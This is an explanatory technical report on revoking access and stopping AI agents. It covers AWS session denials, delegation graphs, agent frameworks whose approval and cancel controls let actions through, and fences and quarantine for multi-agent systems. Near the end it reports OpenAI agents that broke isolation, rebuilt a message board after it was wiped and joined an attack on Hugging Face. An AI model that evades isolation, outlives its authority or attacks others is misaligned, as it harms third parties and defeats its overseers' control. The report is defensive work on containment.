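AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds after the administrator revokes the sessions. This allows for sessions that users start or renew before the policy has reached all of AWS's geographic regions.

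Suppose that John, or a thief with a copy of his credentials, tries to read a file at 9:10. AWS (2025) describes how the system decides whether to allow the request:

1. The request starts out as refused. AWS calls this an implicit deny.
2. AWS looks for an explicit deny in all the policies in the account that apply to the request. It finds the revocation policy, and since John's credentials date from 8:00, the condition is met. AWS refuses the request and looks no further.
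3. If AWS had found no explicit deny, it would have looked for permission. Any organization-wide policies must allow the request. So must a policy attached to the role or, in some cases, to the resource. AWS also checks any limits placed on the role or on that particular session.

The difference between an implicit and an explicit deny matters when a user has a second source of access. For example, a policy attached to a storage folder can grant access directly to John's session. Deleting the role's permissions would leave only an implicit deny, which doesn't override that grant, so John could still open the folder. An explicit deny on the role would override the grant, as B's denial of D overrode C's grant in the 1997 model.

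Within a single account, an explicit deny on the role should be enough, since AWS checks all applicable policies for a denial before it considers any permission. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* nevertheless tells administrators to add an explicit deny to the resource as well.

The revocation policy needs to stay in place only until the credentials it covers expire. With 12-hour sessions, that would be shortly after 9 PM. If the administrator removed it at noon, John's old credentials and any stolen copies would work again for eight hours.

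### Who else loses access, and who gets back in

The policy also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If Mary assumed the same role at 8:30, AWS refuses her requests too, and she may lose unsaved work. She can log in again to get new credentials, which the policy doesn't cover because AWS issued them after the cutoff.

John can do the same if he can still log in. The denial ends his session but doesn't keep him out. The denial is even less resilient than deleting a grant in a database, because John needs nobody's help to return. To stop a user from returning, AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* suggests also removing the user's access, ending the session through which the user reaches AWS, and disabling the user's login.

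The cutoff therefore works best against a thief who has copied a temporary credential but can't obtain another. It works badly against a legitimate user who has become untrustworthy or an attacker who has John's password.

An administrator can also deny access to John alone by denying requests that carry either his session name, which is often his email address, or his source identity, a label that records who originally started the session. The table compares these denials with the other ways of cutting John off at 9:00. It assumes that John has also used his first role to assume a second one, and that the denials aimed at John apply to both roles.

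| Administrator's action | Who loses access at 9:00 | Would a new session work for John? | Does John's session in the second role still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable John's login | nobody | no, he can't start one | yes |
| Delete the first role's permissions | everyone using that role | no | yes |
| Deny credentials for the first role issued before the cutoff | everyone with an earlier session in that role | yes, if he can log in | yes |
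| Deny John's session name | John | no, if it has the same name | only if it has a different name |
| Deny John's source identity | John | no, if it has that identity | no, if the identity was set at the start |

Role chaining, which means using one role to assume another, creates a problem similar to that of a chain of grants. The second role has its own credentials and policies, so AWS doesn't check a denial attached only to the first role, just as B's denial of D didn't affect F in the 1997 model.

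Denying John's session name may not help either, because he can choose a different name for the second session. AWS suggests a separate cutoff for each role he could have reached this way. But this ends other people's sessions in those roles too, and the administrator has to know which roles to include.

Source identity solves the problem more neatly because the label carries over from one role to the next and nobody can change it during a session. A single denial can cover John's sessions in every role along the chain without affecting Mary. However, the company must have set up the label before John started work. AWS lets administrators require it in the rules that determine who may assume a role, so that nobody can start a session without it.

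### Requests that the denial doesn't cover

Denying older sessions doesn't affect long-term access keys, which AWS issues to individual user accounts. Requests made with these keys don't include an issue time, so the condition never applies. If John has such a key for a separate account, he can keep working under that identity, just as Pat could get around a denial by becoming anonymous.

Where an administrator puts the denial also matters. A company with many AWS accounts can issue a denial for all its member accounts at once through a service control policy, which limits what people in those accounts may do. But these policies don't apply to the management account, from which the company runs the others, so the administrator has to add a separate denial there.

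No equivalent protection exists against a hijacked root user, the identity with full control of an account. Administrators can't change the permissions of the root user or of certain temporary credentials that someone created while logged in as root. AWS advises customers not to create such credentials. Like SQL Server's server administrators, the root user has to be protected in some other way.

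Attaching the revocation policy requires permission to edit the role's policies, so someone who can only use the role can't end a colleague's session. However, an attacker who hijacks an administrator account could end everyone's sessions.

### How quickly a denial takes effect

AFS and AWS both check denials at the enforcement point, the component that decides whether to allow an action when it is attempted. In AFS this is the file server, and in AWS it is the software that evaluates each request. Because the denial is kept there and not in the credential, nobody has to find the holder's copies of the credential. But the denial can stop only requests that pass through the enforcement point after the denial has arrived there.

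In AFS, the access list belongs to the directory it protects, so a change can take effect quickly. AWS has to copy each change to data centers around the world. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that this takes time and that some servers may also use stored information until it expires. Policy changes can take a few minutes to work everywhere, and until then a server that hasn't received the denial may still accept John's old credentials.

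This delay could let an attacker escape the denial. Suppose the revocation policy hasn't reached one region by 9:02, and the attacker uses John's credentials there to assume a second role. The denial on the first role won't affect the second role's session, even after the policy arrives. If the first role's rules allow someone to assume it again from within a session, the attacker could also get new credentials for it. AWS would date them 9:02, after the cutoff, so the denial wouldn't cover them.

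The 30-second margin isn't long enough to prevent this if the policy takes several minutes to spread. An administrator can revoke the sessions again later, which moves the cutoff forward and blocks newer credentials for the same role. But any second role would need its own denial.

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated in August 2026, gives more detailed figures for a competing service:

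| Change | Typical delay | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a policy that allows or denies access | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Add someone to a group or remove them from it | several minutes | hours or longer |

Google Cloud adds that removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them, and that changes to nested groups take even longer. To exclude a group member quickly, an administrator should therefore name that person in a denial, as Terry did with Pat, and correct the group afterwards. Adding the person to a group that is already denied access would also work, but could take hours.

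The delay also applies when an administrator lifts a denial. The user may still be refused in some places, so even a brief suspension can last longer than intended.

AWS recommends keeping permission changes out of the parts of an application that must always be available, and checking that a change has spread before relying on it. A security program that automatically denies stolen credentials should therefore test whether they still work, ideally in every region where the thief might use them, before reporting that the thief is locked out.

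A delay of a few minutes is still much better than the 11 hours John could otherwise have kept working. Whether it is short enough depends on what the credentials allow. In that time a program could copy or delete thousands of files, while a person might open only a few. This is also why some designs for AI agents add fences, which are checks that reject actions arriving after a revocation.

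## Withdrawing one delegation in a graph of AI agents

Before a system can cut off AI agents, it has to determine which should lose their authority. In a tree this is simple, because when an orchestrator loses its authority, so does everything below it. It is harder when several orchestrators share a subagent, since one may withdraw its delegation while another still depends on the subagent's work. Two 2026 studies address this problem. VERA, published in August, defines which agents should lose authority, and ResidualAuth, published in September, examines which records a system must keep to identify them.

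### Agents that lose every path

Liu and colleagues draw the agents as points in a graph and each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. A few agents, the roots, have authority from the start. Any other agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. When someone withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*, the agents that should lose authority are:

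T(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents reachable from a root. An agent belongs to T exactly when every path to it used *e*. A program can find T by searching the graph from the roots twice, once with *e* and once without it.

Suppose a root delegates to orchestrators A and B, both of them delegate to a specialist agent C, and C delegates to D. (These letters are agents, not the database users in the running example.) If A withdraws its delegation to C, the path root–B–C–D remains. The search reaches the same agents as before, so T is empty and no agent should lose authority. A system that deletes the subtree below the withdrawn delegation would cut off both C and D. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation and measure it by the number of agents wrongly cut off, which is two in this example.

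Over-revocation interrupts legitimate work, but the opposite error, under-revocation, is a security failure because agents keep authority they should have lost. Suppose the only path is root–A–C–D, and one company runs every agent on it except D, which another company runs. When A withdraws its delegation to C, both C and D should lose authority. If the first company's system deletes delegations only among its own agents, C loses its authority but D keeps it.

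The formula applies only when any one delegation is enough to authorize an agent. If C needs approval from both A and B, then C should be stopped when either one withdraws it, so the system needs a different formula.

### Subtree deletion and the older cascade

VERA's basic idea is decades old, since the classical cascade already spared grants that had other support. VERA corrects some newer designs for AI agents that dropped this protection. The March draft of *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity and delegation, required every revocation to "cascade to all transitive descendants". IETF's *ACAP* (2026), another draft for agent credentials, describes a similar cascade. Deleting all descendants is correct as long as each agent has only one parent, but when agents are shared, it also deletes grants that another parent still supports.

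By late September, Pidlisnyi had reworded the rule. A verifier must now reject any chain that contains the revoked delegation, and each action must rely on a single chain from a root. C could therefore continue under B's delegation after A withdrew its own. But each delegation record names one parent record, so if C delegated to D under A's authority, D's chain contains the revoked delegation and D must stop. Under VERA's formula, D continues because some path still leads to it.

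VERA also preserves more access than the 1997 database model. In the running example, when user B revokes its grant to user D with cascading, the 1997 model deletes D's grant to E because D made that grant before receiving the privilege from C. VERA's formula ignores the order of delegations, so the path A–C–D–E remains valid and E and G keep their access.

This leniency carries a risk. Zhu and Wang warn that a shared agent that simply continues after one of its sources withdraws may "launder" the withdrawn authority. For example, C might continue A's work under B's delegation. Their design records every minimal set of roots that would be enough to authorize an agent, and which of these sets the agent is currently relying on. The agent can continue after a withdrawal only by switching, in one indivisible step, to a set that doesn't include the withdrawn root. VERA determines whether C still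 has authority, but not whether C is using it for the right party. Its records do specify the resource and action that each delegation covers, which narrows the problem.

C may also remain authorized after A withdraws its own delegation. Suppose A has another subagent, X, which has also delegated to C. C then keeps its authority through X, even though that path starts from A's own authority. The path wouldn't count as independent under the test Cramer and colleagues used, but VERA requires only a path that avoids the withdrawn delegation. VERA's rule suits a case where A no longer needs C's help. If an attacker has hijacked C, an operator should withdraw all of C's authority, whoever granted it.

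### Replaying withdrawals in LangGraph

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on workflows built with LangGraph, a software framework for connecting agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input, 18 of them variations on customer support, and ran each 20 times. The 500 runs produced 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in eight, the sharing involved agents run by different organizations.

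They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals, one at a time, and compared several rules with the formula.

| Rule | Withdrawals with the correct result | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's formula | 100% | none |
| Delete the whole subtree | 35.7% | cuts off shared agents |
| Delete only within one organization | 49.0% | misses agents run by others |

VERA got a perfect score because its own formula was the standard of correctness, so the score shows that the software worked but not that the formula is the right policy. The same limit applies to the results for 320 withdrawals chosen because the affected agent had another parent. VERA kept the shared agent in every case and subtree deletion cut it off in every case, as their definitions require.

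The more informative result is that sharing occurred in about half the combinations, but Liu and colleagues designed those workflows themselves, and the 20 repeats added no new graph structures. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. In 31 of these graphs, at least one step had several predecessors. This suggests that sharing is common in practice, although the graphs show the order in which steps run, which may differ from how authority passes between agents. Of the 47 graphs, 29 contained loops, which the formula can't handle directly. In the other 18, subtree deletion gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the connections.

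In stress tests on one type of artificial graph, subtree deletion wrongly cut off agents in every withdrawal sampled, and it cut off more of them in larger graphs. The average ranged from 5.9 agents in a graph of 100 to 79.7 in a more densely connected graph of 2,000. In 200 other random graphs, subtree deletion gave the wrong result for 63.5% to 100% of withdrawals, depending on how the withdrawals were chosen. These graphs contain many shared agents by design, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in real systems.

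### Two withdrawals at the same time

Suppose A and B both withdraw their delegations to C. Considered separately, neither withdrawal removes anyone, because each leaves a path through the other orchestrator:

T(A→C) = ∅ and T(B→C) = ∅

Together they remove every path to C, and therefore to D:

T({A→C, B→C}) = {C, D}

A system that calculates each withdrawal's effect separately and then combines the results would leave both agents running. Hagström and colleagues' test for denials fails in the same way when two managers deny the same user.

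Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases, usually one or a few and never more than five.

The error arises when two servers work from the same outdated graph, or when a program calculates each withdrawal in a list independently. It disappears if the system updates the graph after one withdrawal before calculating the next. A system can also accept the whole list, remove all the delegations and then search the graph once. Avoiding the error matters most in an emergency, such as a stolen key, when an operator may withdraw dozens of delegations at once.

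### Checking a withdrawal across organizations

When several companies run the agents, there may be no single database that holds the whole graph. VERA therefore lets a company check the result of a withdrawal from signed records, without asking a central service. The company running the parent agent signs each delegation, and the company running the child agent signs a complete list of the delegations the child has accepted.

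A proof that C and D have lost authority must include a working path for every agent that keeps its authority. For C and D, it must include all the delegations they accepted and show that each is either revoked or comes from another agent that has lost authority. The signed list prevents a dishonest issuer from hiding B's delegation to make C appear cut off. In the LangGraph tests, the verifier rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation and all 500 revocations signed by someone without authority to issue them.

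For graphs of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took just under half a second. A company needs to do this only when it receives a revocation, not each time an agent acts. But VERA doesn't deliver revocations. A company that hasn't yet received one will keep accepting the agent, just as a distant AWS server may accept old credentials until a new policy reaches it.

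### Dormant grants that can revive

VERA determines who has authority after a withdrawal, but not what happens to the grants that no longer work. Choi and colleagues compare two rules for those grants. Under their cascading rule, the system deletes every grant made by someone who no longer has authority. Under the persistent rule, it deletes only the grant that the revoker named. Onward grants stay on record but are dormant, which means they have no effect while their grantor lacks authority.

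Both rules leave the same agents with access immediately after a revocation, but they differ if someone later restores the lost authority. Suppose an organization grants a right to a manager agent, which grants it to a worker agent. The organization withdraws the manager's right and grants it again a week later. Under the cascading rule, the worker has no access until the manager issues a new grant. Under the persistent rule, the manager's old grant takes effect again and the worker can act immediately.

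Revival is useful when the organization only wanted to pause the manager, and it resembles Cramer and Casini's proposed suspension without a denial. It is dangerous if an attacker hijacked the manager, because when the organization repairs the manager and restores its right, every worker the attacker authorized also regains access unless someone has removed those grants. Pidlisnyi's September draft makes revocation irreversible and includes a rule titled "No Silent Authority Resurrection".

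VERA's definitions appear to allow revival. If A and B both withdraw their delegations to C, C's delegation to D stays in the graph because nobody has revoked it. If B later delegates to C again, there is again a path to D. A system could prevent this by treating each new invocation of C as a separate agent in the graph, which is how Liu and colleagues represent repeated runs.

### The same permissions can lead to different results

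An agent system might try to save memory by recording only who is currently allowed to act. Choi and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. Their smallest example has an organization *o* and two agents, *a* and *b*:

- In one history, *o* has granted the right to *a* and *b*.
- In another, *o* has granted it to *a* and *b*, and *a* has also granted it to *b*.

Both agents can act in either history. If *o* now revokes its grant to *b*, *b* loses the right in the first history but keeps it through *a* in the second. A list of current permissions is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine what the revocation should do.

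A more detailed record of who can pass authority to whom through any number of steps isn't enough either. Suppose *o* has granted the right to *a*, and *a* has granted it to *b*. Adding a direct grant from *o* to *b* doesn't change this record, because *o* could already reach *b* through *a*. But if *o* revokes its grant to *a*, *b* keeps the right only if the direct grant exists.

The general proof extends this example. Arrange *N* agents in a chain that starts at the organization, with each granting the right to the next. Then add any selection of shortcuts, which are grants that skip over one or more agents. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom. Each one can still matter later. To find out whether a particular shortcut exists, revoke every other grant to its recipient and see whether the recipient can still act. The same record of who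 can reach whom therefore covers at least

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

histories that some future revocation would tell apart. For ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts and more than 35 trillion such histories.

### How much the record must hold

Choi and colleagues also calculate the least memory a system needs to decide every future request correctly. The table gives their results for a single right, with an example for 20 agents.

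| Rules for grants | Bits needed for *N* agents | Bits for 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | about *N* | about 20 |
| Cascading, one grantor per agent | proportional to *N* log *N* | about 84 |
| Cascading, any number of grantors | slightly under *N*² | about 400 |
| Persistent, any number of grantors | about *N*² | about 400 |

Supporting revocation may increase the memory needed for each right from one bit per agent, showing whether that agent has the right, to one bit for every possible grant. Allowing each agent only one grantor saves memory, but a specialist shared by several agents then loses its authority as soon as that grantor withdraws.

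Four hundred bits is only 50 bytes, so they take little space to store, even though a real ledger also has to hold names, dates and conditions. But a system can't recover the information after discarding it, and Choi and colleagues prove a limit for this too. Suppose each shortcut is equally likely to exist or not, and someone asks about one chosen at random. A system that has kept only half the information will answer at least 11% of these questions wrongly on average. More reasoning can't reduce the error below this limit unless the system can consult the history again.

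### Models with and without a trusted decision

To test how language models handle such cases, Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of short histories. In one pair, an administrator lets a manager use a messaging channel, and the manager grants the same right to an agent. The agent then receives a second grant, from the administrator in one version and from the manager in the other. Later the administrator revokes the manager's right, and the agent asks to post a message. The request should be allowed in the first version and refused in the second. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero.

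Four open-weight (freely downloadable) models each attempted 16 pairs, using an extract from the history of at most 256 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 solved no pairs, and Mistral Small 4 solved two. When the models also received the correct decision from a trusted ledger, the first three solved all 16 pairs and Mistral Small 4 solved 15. With a placebo tool whose answers were unrelated to the ledger, all four models solved none.

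The trusted ledger gave the models the answer, so their high scores show only that they followed it. The short extract was identical for both versions in all 32 pairs, so it didn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. GPT-5.6 solved none of the pairs from the extract but 30 of 32 from the full history, so the low scores don't show that models can't reason about grants.

Giving a model access to the ledger may not be enough. In a test where Qwen3.6 could choose whether to check the ledger, it checked it in only 24 of 64 cases with its reasoning mode on. It answered all 24 correctly, but solved only 12 of 32 pairs overall because it often answered without checking.

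Another test required models to maintain their own records. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read 64 events, eight at a time, and rewrote a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each batch. That limit was always large enough for a complete and correct ledger.

| Information available when answering | Qwen3.6, pairs solved of 96 | Gemma 4, pairs solved of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
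| A correct ledger | 94 | 88 |

In the pairs that involved cascading revocation, Gemma 4's memories were often unusable because they kept a grant but dropped the earlier grant that supported it. For grants that expired, its memories passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but the model answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

A check outside the model can prevent unauthorized actions even when the model's judgment is poor. Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 cases where the system only advised it, and all eight took effect. In a separate set of 128 cases, a gate checked each attempt against the ledger before allowing it. The model again attempted eight unauthorized actions, and the gate blocked them all. But the gate can't help when a model wrongly refuses an authorized action.

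### What reassigned and suspended grants add to the ledger

After a cascading revocation, a system can discard the deleted grants and still decide later requests correctly. Both alternatives require it to keep more.

When a revoker takes over grants, some recipients gain another grantor, as F did when B took over D's grant in the running example. The memory that Choi and colleagues calculate grows with the number of grantors each agent may have, because any extra grantor could become decisive after a later revocation. The ledger should also include the log of original grantors that Bertino and colleagues suggested.

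When a branch is suspended, the ledger must keep its grants even though nobody can currently use them. If the ledger loses them, lifting the suspension can't restore the branch. The proofs in ResidualAuth don't cover denials, but their reasoning also applies to blocked grants, so the ledger must keep both the grants and the denial.

The agents' memories are a poor place for these records. Stronger models may keep them more accurately than Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 did, but a hijacked orchestrator could falsify its records, and its subagents may have only the information it gave them. A trusted ledger outside the agents avoids these problems, as long as the enforcement point checks it before every action.

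The enforcement point must also be able to identify the agent making each request. Choi and colleagues note that short-lived agents may share one service account. If requests identify only that account, the enforcement point can't distinguish a subagent that has lost its authority from one that still has it, even with a complete ledger.

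## Stopping AI subagents that are already running

A correct ledger and an enforcement point can block a subagent's next request, but they may not stop what the subagent has already started. Suppose a subagent schedules a data export for midnight, and at 11 PM the operator withdraws the authority of the orchestrator above it. The operator can delete the orchestrator's grant and every grant below it, or block the whole branch with denials. Either way, the export still runs if the scheduler has everything it needs and no component rechecks the subagent's authority at midnight.

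### Work that outlives its authority

A queued task may wait hours before a worker program runs it, possibly with the worker's own credentials. A scheduled job can start long after the subagent that created it has exited. Copied credentials may still work, and a subagent may have used one credential to obtain another. An outside service may also have already accepted a request, such as a payment order that a bank can complete without further permission.

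Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown that looks complete but leaves work pending. An orchestrator has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original credential and sees the process exit, but none of this shows whether the queue is empty. A remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a final commitment. Cancellation is also often only a request. MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents, let a service acknowledge a cancellation without guaranteeing that the work has stopped.

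More drastic measures have similar limits. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), shutting down the servers that run the model does not stop the agent's program or withdraw the tool calls it has already issued, and even cutting the power does not undo outside effects. *HGC* (2026), a set of proposed rules for organizations that switch between AI agent providers, requires systems to treat stopping new runs, revoking authority and cancelling work as separate operations. It also bars systems from reporting that a cancellation undid an outside effect unless there is evidence that another action reversed it.

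A revocation can also fail to reach the enforcement point. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent revocations through two receivers to eight gateways that controlled access to tools. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the sender saw a successful delivery. But its gateways kept accepting calls, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. The proportion follows from the setup, because the researchers had assigned 112 calls to those four gateways. The experiment does show that a stored revocation can have no effect at some gateways without the sender seeing any sign of failure.

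Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a notice, and receives an acknowledgment. The receiver stores the notice, every gateway enforces the revocation, and no forbidden effect occurs during a set observation period. They count the revocation as complete only when the gateways have confirmed enforcement and separate checks on the files and databases have found no forbidden effect.

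### Approval pauses in six agent frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that manages the agent's steps and tool calls. Frameworks usually include controls for pausing a run until a person approves an action, cancelling the run or limiting how long it may take. In July, Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, reported tests of these controls in six open-source frameworks. Khan's definition of a stop has four conditions:

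- While a run waits for approval, no action that the controls are supposed to hold back takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for example when it hands over an email for delivery. So an agent may keep computing after a stop, as long as nothing reaches the outside world. The frameworks don't formally guarantee these conditions. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and published advice to developers. A failure therefore shows that a control does less than an operator would expect, but not necessarily that it has a bug.

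Most of the tests used no language model. Khan wrote small programs in which ordinary functions stood in for the agent's steps and each action added an entry to a log, which showed when the action took effect and how many times. Khan defined what would count as failure before running each program, and the results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

In the approval test, one branch of a step requested approval while a parallel branch performed an action. In all five frameworks that have an approval gate, the action took effect during the pause for approval. One of the five is the JavaScript version of another, so there are four independent designs. The sixth framework, CrewAI, requests human review only after a tool has run.

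The pause suspends only the branch that triggered it. The other branches in the same step finish before the framework returns control to the caller, so even an instant rejection comes too late to stop them. Khan confirmed this in LangGraph with 1,000 randomly generated workflows. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps or the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by putting sensitive actions in a later step than the approval, though less work then runs in parallel.

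Khan then ran each of four language models 100 times on each of three tasks in LangGraph, using tasks that had shown the problem in earlier tests. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the run was waiting for approval. This happened in 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's model. LangGraph let the action through every time a model issued it in parallel with other calls, so the models' counts differ because some did this more often than others.

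The 18% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. On customer service tasks from an independent benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Newer models may behave differently. That wouldn't affect the tests run without a model, but changes in later releases of the frameworks might.

### Cancelled and timed-out work that finished anyway

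The table gives Khan's results for approval, cancellation and time limits.

| Framework | Parallel action took effect during an approval pause | Cancelled action took effect | Timed-out action took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes, on a separate thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | yes, on a separate thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | yes, on a separate thread | yes |
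| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | yes, on a separate thread | no |
| CrewAI | no approval gate | yes | yes, before it reported the timeout |

When a user cancels a run, Python can interrupt some kinds of code, but not a function on a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest). The caller receives confirmation of the cancellation, but the function keeps running until it finishes. In LangGraph.js, even the kind of code that Python can interrupt ran to completion. An operator can't tell from the confirmation which kind of code was running.

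The frameworks differ most on time limits, which suggests that better designs are possible. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer discovers the problem before anything runs. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect.

Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user cancelled it. None of the reports describes a parallel action taking effect during an approval pause. Such failures may be rare, or the operators may never have learned that the action happened.

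*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets similar requirements for a harness, the program that runs a model's tools. After a stop, no tool may start, the harness must withdraw open approval requests, and helper agents must stop. In one of its examples, an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, and the step runs if the user then clicks "Allow". The harness can check for a stop once per step or before every tool call. Checking once per step takes less work, but a tool can still start if the stop comes between checks.

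### A gate that every action must pass

Khan proposes SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool sends an email or makes a payment, it submits the action to SoundGate and waits for an answer. Each submission includes an identifier for the run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
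2. If SoundGate has already released the same action, refuse the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs branches in parallel and leaves threads running after a cancellation. But when a leftover thread submits its action, SoundGate refuses it, much as a denial would. The refusal applies to a run rather than a user, so if an orchestrator's subagents have separate run identifiers, the operator must cancel each run to stop the branch.

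When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. SoundGate also blocked the failures that the earlier tests had found in each of the six frameworks. To see whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 customer service conversations in which every change received immediate approval. SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted and added about a millisecond to each. Khan calls this a first signal, since 20 conversations are too few to compare success rates precisely.

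These results hold only if every action with an outside effect passes through SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool's actions take effect unchecked. Khan therefore tested operating system rules that let a tool's process reach only SoundGate on the network, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Other rules can restrict access to files and to other programs on the same computer, but for any channel the rules don't cover, the developer still has to remember to connect the tool to SoundGate.

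SoundGate also can't recall an action after releasing it. If an operator cancels a run while a bank is processing a released payment, the payment may still go through. Tools must refuse to act if they can't reach SoundGate, so an outage stops legitimate work too.

### Retiring a root's authority step by step

A branch of subagents may have spread work across services run by several companies, and an operator needs to know when all those services have stopped accepting the branch's work. The protocol that Zhu and Wang proposed in September addresses this for one root, whose authority has a version number. Suppose root A has authorized the orchestrator under version 7, and the operator now wants to shut down everything that relies on that authorization.

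1. **Retire the current authority.** A central ledger marks version 7 as retired and moves A to version 8. In the same operation, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents have already sent under version 7. Nobody can now issue, extend or pass on authority under version 7, but existing work can still take effect.
2. **Install a refusal at each service.** Each service sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any action relying on version 7 from that moment on. For relevant actions that it accepted before the fence, the service issues signed receipts. Services can install their fences at different times and needn't compare clocks, because each one only has to know whether it accepted an action before or after its own fence.
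3. **Account for messages in transit.** Two services can each truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Each message therefore has a unique identifier and must have exactly one final outcome. Either the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
4. **Rebind shared work to another root.** A subagent that also has sufficient authority from root B may switch to it in one indivisible step. The switch needs a new authorization decision for the same remaining work, and the subagent's own subagents don't inherit it.

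A separate program then checks the evidence from all the services and returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means no listed service can accept another action under version 7 and receipts account for the relevant earlier actions. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence of remaining work, such as an open task or an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because a service can't install a fence. Waiting alone never changes another verdict to "quiescent", so one service that stays unreachable can prevent confirmation forever.

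In the export example, the scheduler may still start the job at midnight, but the export service's fence blocks it. An export that the service accepted at 10:59 PM, before the shutdown, may still finish. Even a "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that anyone has undone earlier effects or that all agents are idle.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local system, without any outside services. In some of them, a worker attempts an action it had scheduled before the shutdown, which isolates the effect of the fence.

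| Measures taken | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Retired authority, no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired authority and a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Same, after a restart or with an outdated process | 0 of 2 |

All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker accepted every result and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. These tests support the protocol's logic, but they don't show that real providers could supply the fences, receipts and message records it needs.

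### Fences and denials, rebinding and reassignment

Zhu and Wang's fences act much like the denials in the 1997 database model, and rebinding resembles noncascading revocation, though they don't draw the comparison themselves. A fence leaves the subagent's credentials and tasks in place but blocks their use. Rebinding lets work continue under a different source of authority.

Unlike a denial, which blocks a named user, a fence blocks one version of one root's authority. A subagent that uses root B's authority can pass the fence against root A. Root A can also authorize the same subagent again under version 8, and the old fence won't stop it. To exclude a hijacked subagent altogether, the operator would still need a denial that names it.

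A fence also has a broader and more lasting effect than the 1997 denial. It stops everyone who relies on the retired version, at any depth. Nobody can restore that version by lifting the fence, so in that respect a fence is closer to deletion.

Rebinding is stricter than reassignment because a subagent can rebind only if other authority already supports its work. Otherwise the work must stop, whereas a noncascading revoke can protect even people who had no other source of authority. Rebinding also produces a signed receipt that names the old and new authority, which avoids the gap in the record that reassignment creates.

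Subagents that are offline during a shutdown may also come back later with an old credential. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), also by Zhu and Wang, extends the approach to agents that replace or copy themselves. When an operator cuts an ancestor's authority, the system refuses the next checked action of every descendant that depends on that authority, including those that were offline or that start later. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent root. Rolling an agent back to its old software doesn't restore its old authority.

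### Containing part of a multi-agent system

An operator may also need to stop subagents whose authority is valid. If one agent produces a false result, others may read it and act on it within their own permissions. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case. The system uses a record of what each agent has read, whereas VERA's formula uses a record of which agent has authorized which.

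In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping the running agents hadn't removed the access that let new ones do the same thing.

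When an alert identifies a faulty result, Airlock traces every agent that has used it, directly or through other agents. By default, it applies a full quarantine, which pauses those agents and blocks their outputs. A more selective response, the optimized cut, looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that still separates the faulty data from protected actions. For example, it might withdraw an assistant's permission to control lamps but let the assistant keep answering questions.

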